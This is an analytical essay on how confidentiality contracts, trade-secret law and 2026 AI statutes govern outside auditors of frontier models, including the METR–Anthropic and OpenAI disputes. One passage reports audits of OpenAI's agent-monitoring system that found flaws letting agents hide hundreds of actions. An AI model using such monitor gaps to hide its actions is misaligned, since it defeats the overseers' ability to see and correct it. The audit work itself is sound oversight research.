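In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue people who misuse its trade secrets. Information is a trade secret under the Act only if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily discover it, and if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's Directive 2016/943 sets a similar test and requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". The weights of a trillion-parameter model should meet both definitions if the developer guards them.

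A developer can lose trade secret protection by showing a secret to someone who has no duty to keep it. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that such a disclosure extinguishes the owner's property right in the secret. A developer therefore needs outside auditors to sign a confidentiality agreement before it shows them the training recipe, even if it trusts them completely. If the developer then left the recipe in an open cloud folder, a court might decide that it had not taken reasonable measures to keep the recipe secret, despite the agreement.

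An agreement can also prohibit conduct that trade-secret law permits. American and European law both allow reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a lawfully obtained product. Without an agreement forbidding it, an auditor that inferred the model's dimensions from its output probabilities might have acted lawfully.

A contract can also cover information that is not a trade secret. Suppose the biology team finds an email in which a manager dismisses a warning about the removed knowledge. The email would embarrass the developer but hardly help a competitor. If the agreement defines confidential information as everything non-public, the team has still promised to keep the email secret.

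### The usual clauses

Developers rarely publish their contracts with auditors. The table lists clauses common in commercial agreements of this kind and the problem each could cause in the biology audit.

| Clause | What the auditor usually promises | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | To use the material only for the agreed purpose | A narrow purpose could rule out a follow-up test that nobody had planned |
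| Return or destruction | To give back or delete every copy when the work ends | The team needs some evidence to defend its findings later |
| Breach notice | To report a leak within a fixed number of hours | The clock may start only when the team is certain |
| Liability | To pay for losses it causes, often up to a limit | The loss could exceed everything the auditor owns |
| Insurance | To carry a set amount of cover | Many policies exclude deliberate acts and some attacks by states |
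| Conflicts | To declare investments and rival clients, and sometimes to refuse other work | The auditor may lose the clients that keep it independent |
| Publication | To show the developer a draft, and sometimes to get its consent | The developer may decide by itself what is confidential |

Deletion is hard to prove, because a missing file looks the same whether or not a copy exists elsewhere. The auditor could encrypt every copy from the start and destroy the key at the end, which would make forgotten backups unreadable, but this would not help if someone had already copied the decrypted file. The contract should let the auditor keep its scores, its methods and the hashes of the models it tested, since it would need them to answer a developer who later disputed the result.

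Because people can't delete what they remember, some contracts have a "residuals" clause, which lets staff use general knowledge they retain in memory. A developer would dislike such a clause, but if the contract banned all use of remembered knowledge, the biology team might break it merely by suspecting, at the next company, a flaw it had already seen at this one.

A deadline for reporting a breach helps only if the auditor notices the breach. A thief took METR's API key in March 2026, and a 24-hour deadline that began on discovery would not have started until about three weeks later. The deadline should start when the auditor reasonably suspects a breach, because a false alarm does the developer little harm. It should also apply to the developer, whose systems might leak the auditor's test questions.

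### Why damages cannot undo a leak

If stolen weights cost the developer $2 billion, an auditor with $10 million of insurance and $5 million in savings could pay at most 0.75% of the loss. Commercial contracts often limit liability to the fee. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so its limit would be zero. Even the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months in 2026 would cover less than 4% of such a loss.

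A court could also order the auditor to delete its copies, but other people who had downloaded the weights would keep theirs, and a thief in an uncooperative country could ignore the order. Once the weights were freely available, they would probably lose trade secret protection. Someone harmed by the restored biology knowledge would have no claim under the auditor's contract with the developer.

A liability clause can make an auditor more careful to prevent leaks. But unlimited liability would tend to drive away careful auditors with assets to lose, while a firm with no assets could agree to any terms at little risk. It would be more sensible to limit liability for honest mistakes but not for deliberate leaks, and to put most of the effort into checking the auditor's security before it gets access to the weights.

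### What a contract cannot forbid

Some disclosures are lawful regardless of what an auditor has signed. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives individuals immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and individual contractors. An employer that doesn't cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from the people it failed to notify.

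The US Securities and Exchange Commission forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. This rule matters more as AI developers sell shares to the public, because a false claim about a model's safety could then mislead investors as well as customers.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people, including staff of a company's contractors, who report breaches of certain EU laws, and no contract can remove that protection. Whistleblowers can tell the public about a breach if the authorities fail to act on a report or if the public interest is in imminent danger.

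These protections don't cover conduct that is dangerous but legal. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees wrote an open letter about the lack of protection for people who wanted to speak up, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. California has since passed a law that protects frontier developers' own employees who work on serious safety risks, but it would probably not help the staff of an outside auditor.

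The same California law forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a member of the biology team believed the developer had lied about removing the knowledge, they could report it confidentially to the state's attorney general. If the developer had made an honest mistake and then refused to correct it, the legal position would be much less clear, and whether the public learned of the mistake might depend on the publication clause.

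### How courts handle secret code

Courts have long needed to let one company's experts examine another's secrets. The federal court for Northern California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for such cases. Under this order, the owner shows its source code on a secured computer in a secured room with no internet connection. The experts cannot copy the code to a device, but they can ask for paper copies of the limited portions they need for court filings. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they do not record or copy the code.

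The model order also limits the owner's control. An owner that objects to a particular expert has to show that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need for that person. It also has to justify any confidentiality marking the other side challenges, and the court can punish it for marking material for an improper purpose.

In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it for copyright infringement agreed on terms for inspecting its training data. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data on a secured, offline computer at OpenAI's San Francisco office after signing a confidentiality agreement and showing identification. They could not bring in phones, cameras or their own computers. They could take notes, including on a computer that OpenAI supplied, but could not copy the training data into their notes.

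Inspectors who work on the owner's machine depend on the owner not to disrupt their work. In a separate lawsuit in New York, OpenAI gave newspapers two virtual machines for searching its training data. In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the newspapers' work on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change the newspapers had requested.

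Courts are a good source of rules for auditors because lawyers have tested these arrangements between companies that distrust each other. The biology audit is harder in one respect, because its team has to change the model and run it, while experts in a lawsuit mostly read and search. The newspapers could also complain to a judge within days, while an auditor that loses its work on a developer's server can rely only on the contract.

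### Chemical weapons inspectors

International inspectors visit chemical plants to check that governments are complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They may see valuable commercial secrets, so the treaty has an annex on confidentiality. Each inspector signs a secrecy agreement that lasts throughout their employment and for five years afterwards. Inspection reports contain only facts relevant to the treaty, and a commission can settle some disputes over leaks.

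The treaty also allows "managed access" during inspections that one country demands of another. The inspected country can cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer displays and ask the inspectors to test samples only for the presence or absence of banned chemicals. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. An AI developer could similarly hide its architecture from the biology team but let the team's code report whether the knowledge had come back.

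That duty to offer a substitute is the most useful part for AI audits. No country appears to have ever demanded one of these inspections, though, so there is no record of how well the duty works. The treaty also offers little guidance on publication, because its inspectors report to an organisation of governments that can act on what it learns without publishing it. A private AI auditor cannot give a developer orders, and much of its influence comes from what it can publish.

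### Earlier publication terms

Before the arguments of autumn 2026, METR had published several assessments that relied on confidential information. In October 2025, after comparing the full and public drafts of an Anthropic risk report, it judged the redactions "justified on balance" (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it reviewed the unredacted version of a later Anthropic report and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026).

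METR criticised Anthropic even though the company had given it access to secrets. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a private report each. The developers could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

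### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

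Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with chose what to conclude and publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

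The account comes from unnamed sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of it. Reuters also saw a contract, already in use, that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such terms are normal between companies, but they are more troubling in a safety audit because the developer may be the only party that can decide whether an embarrassing fact is confidential.

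On 15 October, Anthropic announced the terms it had agreed with METR and described three tiers of access. The table summarises the publication rights that Reuters reported.

| Tier | What the evaluator gets | Can it publish without approval? | Can it publicly challenge redactions? | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | No | Not stated | SecureBio |
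| Second | More information | Yes | Yes | None |
| Third | Access much like an employee's | Yes | Yes | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, which makes SecureBio the closest real counterpart to the biology team. Anthropic can block publication by reviewers in SecureBio's tier. SecureBio has published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

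Anthropic says it has the lower tier because new evaluators have to learn how its models work. A newcomer may well misread a result or fail to recognise a secret. Rights to comment on drafts and redact secrets would address these problems without a right to block the whole report.

A developer that can choose which reports are published can mislead readers even if every published report is honest. Suppose ten evaluators review a developer, seven favourably and three critically, and the developer approves all the favourable reviews and one critical one. The public would see eight reviews, 88% of them favourable, although only 70% of the original ten were. Readers might not know that two were missing, because an agreement can also keep an audit's existence secret. METR (2026), for example, applies its confidentiality levels to its relationships with developers as well as to the material they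 share.

METR's terms are much better, because Anthropic cannot veto its findings and can demand redactions only in narrow categories. These include customer data, information covered by lawyer–client privilege and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. CNA introduces a similar list with "such as", so there may be other categories.

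Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because the inspectors' agency can order a bank to change what it does, even though most of their findings stay secret by law. METR has no such power, so redactions limit its influence more than secrecy limits a bank regulator's.

In OpenAI's summer pilot, METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. Soni and Mehraj write that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not disclose on their own that it had done so.

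OpenAI had good reason to withhold instructions for evading its monitoring, at least until it fixed the flaws. It said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The secrecy about redactions is harder to defend, because knowing that OpenAI had removed something would rarely help an attacker. This secrecy also differs from what OpenAI called its standard practice. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

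### METR's November assessment

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined internal test scores for unreleased models and data on training, and interviewed about 15 staff members. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

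METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, along with a detailed description of the data METR had seen. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

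METR used that right fully. Its summary, republished in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

METR said that much of the missing evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. This uncertainty makes the missing evidence matter more. If the evidence had all supported the same conclusion, readers would lose less by taking a trusted auditor's word for it.

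Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made it "harder for others to check METR's work". In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The safety reason is plausible, but the redactions also protected Anthropic's business while it prepared to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision to redact.

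The assessment is a weak test of whether Anthropic would tolerate damaging criticism, since McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's critical review in May is better evidence on that question. The assessment also does not test the October terms, because McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them, according to Scripps News. The narrower categories in the newer agreement do not obviously cover test scores or staff surveys, so METR might have been able to publish more under that agreement.

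### The OpenAI dismissals

An auditor also depends on the developer's employees, who have their own confidentiality duties. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

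Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said he had received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

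Balesni gave a similar account. He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI rejected both accounts. It said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the breach went beyond what they had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said OpenAI accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

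Outsiders cannot settle this dispute over the dismissals, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they have not seen it. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That does not seem to have happened, since OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors in November.

The effect on an audit could be serious even if OpenAI was right. An employee who does not know which answers might cost them their job will tell an auditor less. The Indian Express quotes Wang's warning that people who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". A developer could reduce this fear by giving staff a written list of what they may discuss with the auditor and a person to ask when they are unsure. UA.News reports that Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR's embedded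 team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

### Where protecting secrets ends

A useful test for removing a sentence is whether it would let a competitor or an attacker do something they otherwise couldn't. If removing it would only make the developer look better, the developer is controlling criticism. The table applies this test to sentences that the biology team might put in a draft report.

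| Sentence in the draft | Could a rival or attacker use it? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "The developer changed layers 30 to 45 using these settings." | Yes, to copy the method | Publish only a general description |
| "These 128 texts restored the knowledge." | Yes, if they had the weights | Publish the number of texts and withhold the texts |
| "After fine-tuning, the score rose from 26% to 66%." | Hardly | Publish |
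| "A manager knew this before the announcement." | No | Check the fact, leave out the name and publish |
| "The developer's claim is false." | No | Publish, with the developer's reply if it wants one |

The hardest sentences to redact are both useful to a rival and necessary to the argument, as is much of the evidence in METR's November assessment. The auditor can sometimes give a range instead of an exact figure. If even a range reveals too much, a second auditor could read the unredacted version and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The developer could also claim legal privilege over the fourth sentence if the team learned the fact in it from a lawyer's advice.

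The test applies to edits as well as redactions. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Clearer wording helps everyone, but a gentler tone does not protect trade secrets. The auditor should therefore be free to ignore a developer's comments on tone, and could publish them alongside the report.

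Redaction categories work best if the two sides fix them before the audit starts, when nobody knows which facts will be embarrassing. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes Anthropic's categories as predefined. The contract's wording also matters, because a developer could stretch "architecture" to cover almost any explanation of why a model behaves as it does. None of the three reported categories clearly covers the texts that restored the biology knowledge, so the contract for that audit would need a fourth for dangerous technical details.

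A right to disclose redactions adds almost no burden and requires no new institution. It should let the auditor mark each redaction, name the category of material removed, and say whether the conclusion depends on it. Readers of METR's November assessment know that important evidence is missing, but readers of the OpenAI pilot's summary are not told whether anything was removed. Disclosure does not restore the missing evidence, though, and a developer willing to accept some bad publicity can still redact as much as the contract allows.

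Only an arbiter could overrule a bad redaction. The developer and auditor could choose an arbiter before the audit, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, and agree to accept the arbiter's decisions. As in the Californian court's model order, the developer should have to justify each redaction that the auditor challenges. The arbiter would be one more person who knew the secrets, but would need to see only the disputed passages and could read them on the developer's premises.

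Arbitration can also delay publication. METR published its November assessment a week after finishing its work at Anthropic, and a month-long dispute would have made it much less timely. The auditor should therefore be able to publish the undisputed material immediately, mark what is missing, and later add any passages the arbiter restores. In the biology audit, the public would learn right away that fine-tuning had brought the knowledge back, even if the two sides still disagreed about how much of the method to reveal.

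## Which security duties does the law already place on auditors?

A confidentiality agreement contains only the duties that the developer and the auditor agreed to. A law could set minimum duties for every auditor, with penalties for neglecting them. In 2026 several governments passed or proposed laws on outside audits of frontier AI. Most of these laws and proposals cover the auditor's competence and independence in detail but barely address how the auditor should protect what it receives.

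What each law would mean for the biology audit depends on whether the law requires an audit, whether the auditor can demand the weights, what security the auditor must maintain, who checks that security, and what happens to an auditor that leaks.

### Evaluations by the European Commission

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment of text. If the trillion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every fragment, training on 1.7 trillion fragments would take it past this threshold, and about 17 trillion would take it past the 10²⁶ threshold that American states use.

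Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, but lets the developer do this itself. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may run its own evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, but the Commission's implementing regulation of August 2026 does. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the clearest legal claim to a frontier model's weights in any of the laws compared here, but only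 the Commission can use it, not an auditor that the developer hires.

Article 78, the confidentiality rule, requires the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Further duties apply only to the authorities, which may request no more data than is strictly necessary, must take "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", and must delete the data once they no longer need it.

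An outside expert whom the Commission appoints for the biology audit would therefore have to keep the developer's secrets. But the Act places the cybersecurity duty on the Commission, which would have to pass it on through the expert's contract or have the expert work on the Commission's machines. Article 68 requires experts to have expertise, independence from AI developers, and the ability to work diligently and objectively, but its criteria do not include a background check.

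It is less clear whether Article 78 covers an auditor hired by the developer. If the developer uses the audit to show that it complies with the Act, the auditor is arguably "involved in the application" of the Act, but a court could also treat the auditor as an ordinary private contractor. No court appears to have decided the question.

"Adequate and effective" also doesn't specify a security level, so the Commission could argue that SL3 is adequate for a copy of the weights, and the developer could argue for SL4. A separate 2023 EU regulation does require the EU's institutions, including the Commission, to manage their cyber risks, and it gives an inter-institutional board the task of monitoring them.

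The AI Act sets no fine for an expert who leaks. EU officials have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave, and they can face disciplinary action. The developer could seek damages from the EU but would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law. Any claim against a private expert would depend on the contract and national law.

### Evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

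The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to test their models and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. A developer that could not find an evaluator must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the model's risks.

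To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk concerned, "appropriate internal and external information security protocols", and an agreement to protect commercially confidential information. No other text discussed here makes the evaluator's own security a condition of taking part. But the developer decides what is "appropriate", so it could avoid the evaluation by insisting on SL4, finding no evaluator that meets it, and concluding that nobody is qualified. The AI Office could reasonably ask why the developer had not let evaluators work on its servers.

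The Code calls for evaluators to have adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but it does not guarantee them a copy of the weights. It also calls for developers to consider the security risks of granting this access.

Each signatory also sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers that its protections should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The goal is most naturally read as covering copies of the weights held by evaluators, though the Code does not state this. The protections must last throughout the model's life, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, with no exception for copies that leave the developer's premises. The Code's registry of devices and locations that store the weights would also have to include the auditor's server.

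The developer remains responsible, however. If thieves took the weights from the biology team's server, the AI Office could ask the developer why it had failed to meet its goal, but the team itself has made no commitment to the AI Office. The Code's background checks apply to employees and contractors who could obtain the weights. A paid auditor would probably count as a contractor, but this is less certain for an organisation such as METR, which does its evaluations without payment.

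The Code also exempts models from these protections if they are less capable than a model whose weights are freely available. As open models improve, more of the older closed models will become exempt, even if their developers still regard the weights as secret.

### Illinois

Illinois has the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit (DLA Piper, July 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

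The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's main section. Its requirements include publishing and following a safety framework, reporting on new models, and making no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor receives "all materials reasonably necessary" for this check, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act does not specify whether "materials" include the model or its weights.

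The biology team could make a fair argument for access to the model. If the developer has announced that it removed the hazardous knowledge, that is a statement about catastrophic risk, and nobody can verify it without fine-tuning the model. The developer would have a good reply, because the ban on misleading statements does not apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, and the auditor could assess both conditions from emails and test records.

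The Act leaves the auditor's security to the developer. The developer "may" restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, require the auditor to work on its premises, and impose confidentiality, but it does not have to do any of these. The developer's framework must cover how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but this requirement does not cover giving a copy to an auditor, because that transfer is authorised.

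During debate on the Illinois bill, state Senate Republican leader John Curran objected that nothing in it would stop his "next-door neighbor" from acting as the auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then set out who may do the audits. An auditor now needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. An auditor that has no security staff and uses an ordinary office server could still meet all these conditions.

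The Illinois Act penalizes only developers, so an auditor that loses the weights faces no penalty under it. A developer that does not commission an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act.

Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the unauthorised copying of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied the trillion-parameter model from the auditor's server and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. The auditor has no reporting duty of its own, so even if the theft did lead to death or injury, the 72 hours would start only when the developer learned enough to suspect an incident.

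The state would also know little about the audit. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer sends the authorities a redacted copy and keeps the full one for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. If the auditor's notes or the full report reach the authorities, the Act exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, so they could not leak that way.

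### California and New York

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither forces a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state's Government Operations Agency can designate auditors as "independent verification organizations". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the agency to consider at least an auditor's ability to assess risks, its technical staff, its conflicts of interest and its independence.

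That list omits security, but the agency's procedures for suspending or removing an auditor must take account of "lapses in cybersecurity". The agency could therefore approve an auditor without examining its servers and act only after a breach. Testing security before approval would make more sense, and the agency is free to add this to its criteria. The working groups that will advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies, who would have an interest in asking for such a test.

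AB 1405 is less voluntary, because from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. The legislature's summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), lists rules on independence, objectivity and integrity. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

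An earlier version would also have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The summary of the latest version does not list that ban. The general duty of integrity may still cover confidentiality, but an auditor would find it harder to predict what that duty requires.

The registry might not apply to the biology audit in any case. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, the registry might not cover an auditor that a developer invites to test a claim about its model.

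New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking California's earlier frontier law and the amended RAISE Act, and identifies the audit as its most notable addition. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise identifies Illinois as the only one of the three states to require an audit. The New York law therefore gives auditors no right to the weights and has no security rules for auditors. If a New York developer brings in an auditor, their contract governs the work.

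### The FRONTIER Act bill

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a national system with two kinds of outside review. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026. It was still pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Large developers would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need continuous assessment by a verification organisation licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. That organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

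Both kinds of auditor could demand timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for their work. The word "systems" would give the biology team a much better argument for testing the model than the Illinois wording does, but it would not necessarily entitle the team to a copy of the model.

The bill would also limit the restrictions developers could place on licensed organisations. Security rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information", and the organisation would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access. These requirements would make it harder for a developer to block inconvenient tests.

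But the clause leaves out cybersecurity, public safety and national security, which the clause on annual compliance audits includes. A developer that wanted to keep the restored biology knowledge on an isolated machine would be doing so more to protect the public than its business. It could argue, probably successfully, that the weights are also a trade secret, but a record of how to restore hazardous knowledge might be harder to fit into the clause. Adding the missing purposes would be a simple fix.

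Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an applicant for a licence would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods and its staff's technical qualifications. The bill requires a secure way to submit reports, but it names no security standard or background check for applicants. The Commerce Department could set a standard under its power to make other rules reasonably necessary for licensing, but it would not have to.

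The bill also does not list security among its grounds for revoking a licence, though an organisation could lose its licence for failing to meet its obligations, which might include confidentiality. The civil penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to developers.

Licensed organisations would also receive broad immunity from lawsuits over losses "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model they had assessed. The purpose seems reasonable, because few organisations would certify a dangerous model if they could be sued for everything it later did. But the immunity is harder to justify when the auditor's own poor security led to the harm. If thieves stole the model from a licensed auditor's poorly protected server and used it to make a biological weapon, the auditor could claim immunity from the victims' lawsuits unless the victims proved wilful misconduct by clear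 and convincing evidence. Proof of carelessness would not be enough.

The victims could respond that the immunity does not cover a theft from the auditor, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by what the developer does with the model, including how the developer stores it. The text does not settle this. The developer's own claim for the lost value of its weights looks less likely to be barred, because that loss does not depend on any catastrophe.

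The bill handles theft better than Illinois does. Any unauthorised access to weights, or unauthorised copying of them, would count as a critical safety incident even if no one was hurt. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened.

If the bill passed, it could replace the Illinois audit requirement. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would prevent states from placing new audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, and names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive because they regulate auditors and place no duties on developers.

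### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described it as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory that never appointed an auditor would break a public promise but would owe no penalty. The accord would give an appointed auditor no legal right to see the weights, and the auditor's security duties would still come from its contract.

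### Government testers in the US and UK

Staff at government institutes have firmer legal duties than private auditors, because general rules for public employees cover them. At the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. Federal law also requires agencies to run information security programmes, which inspectors general or other independent reviewers evaluate every year. These rules do not let the centre demand a model, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily.

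The UK has no law requiring frontier AI audits, and AISI has no statutory power to demand access. AISI is part of a government department, so its staff must follow the government's security policies. Under the GovAssure scheme, departments measure their important systems against a national framework, and independent reviewers check the results. These rules are administrative, so the government can change them without asking Parliament.

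The Official Secrets Act 1989 adds criminal penalties for civil servants and government contractors. It covers only certain kinds of information, such as defence secrets and material whose release would help someone commit a crime. A company's weights do not automatically qualify, although instructions for restoring hazardous biology knowledge might. Disclosing protected material without authority can lead to two years in prison. Failing to take reasonable care of it is also an offence, with a maximum of three months, and is the closest that any of these countries comes to punishing an auditor for careless storage.

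A private British evaluator working for a developer has no comparable duty. It is bound by its contract and by the general law on confidential information. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to pass on trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign power, with a maximum of 14 years in prison, but the offence does not cover carelessness. Data protection law requires every organisation to secure personal data, and allows fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. A British evaluator therefore has a clearer statutory duty to protect personal data, such as the names of people it interviewed, than to protect model weights.

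### The laws compared

The table covers duties specific to AI audits and the main general rules for government testers. In every row, the developer may also be able to sue under a contract or trade-secret law.

| Law or arrangement | Must an outside audit take place? | Can the auditor demand weights? | Auditor's security duties | Who checks? | Penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
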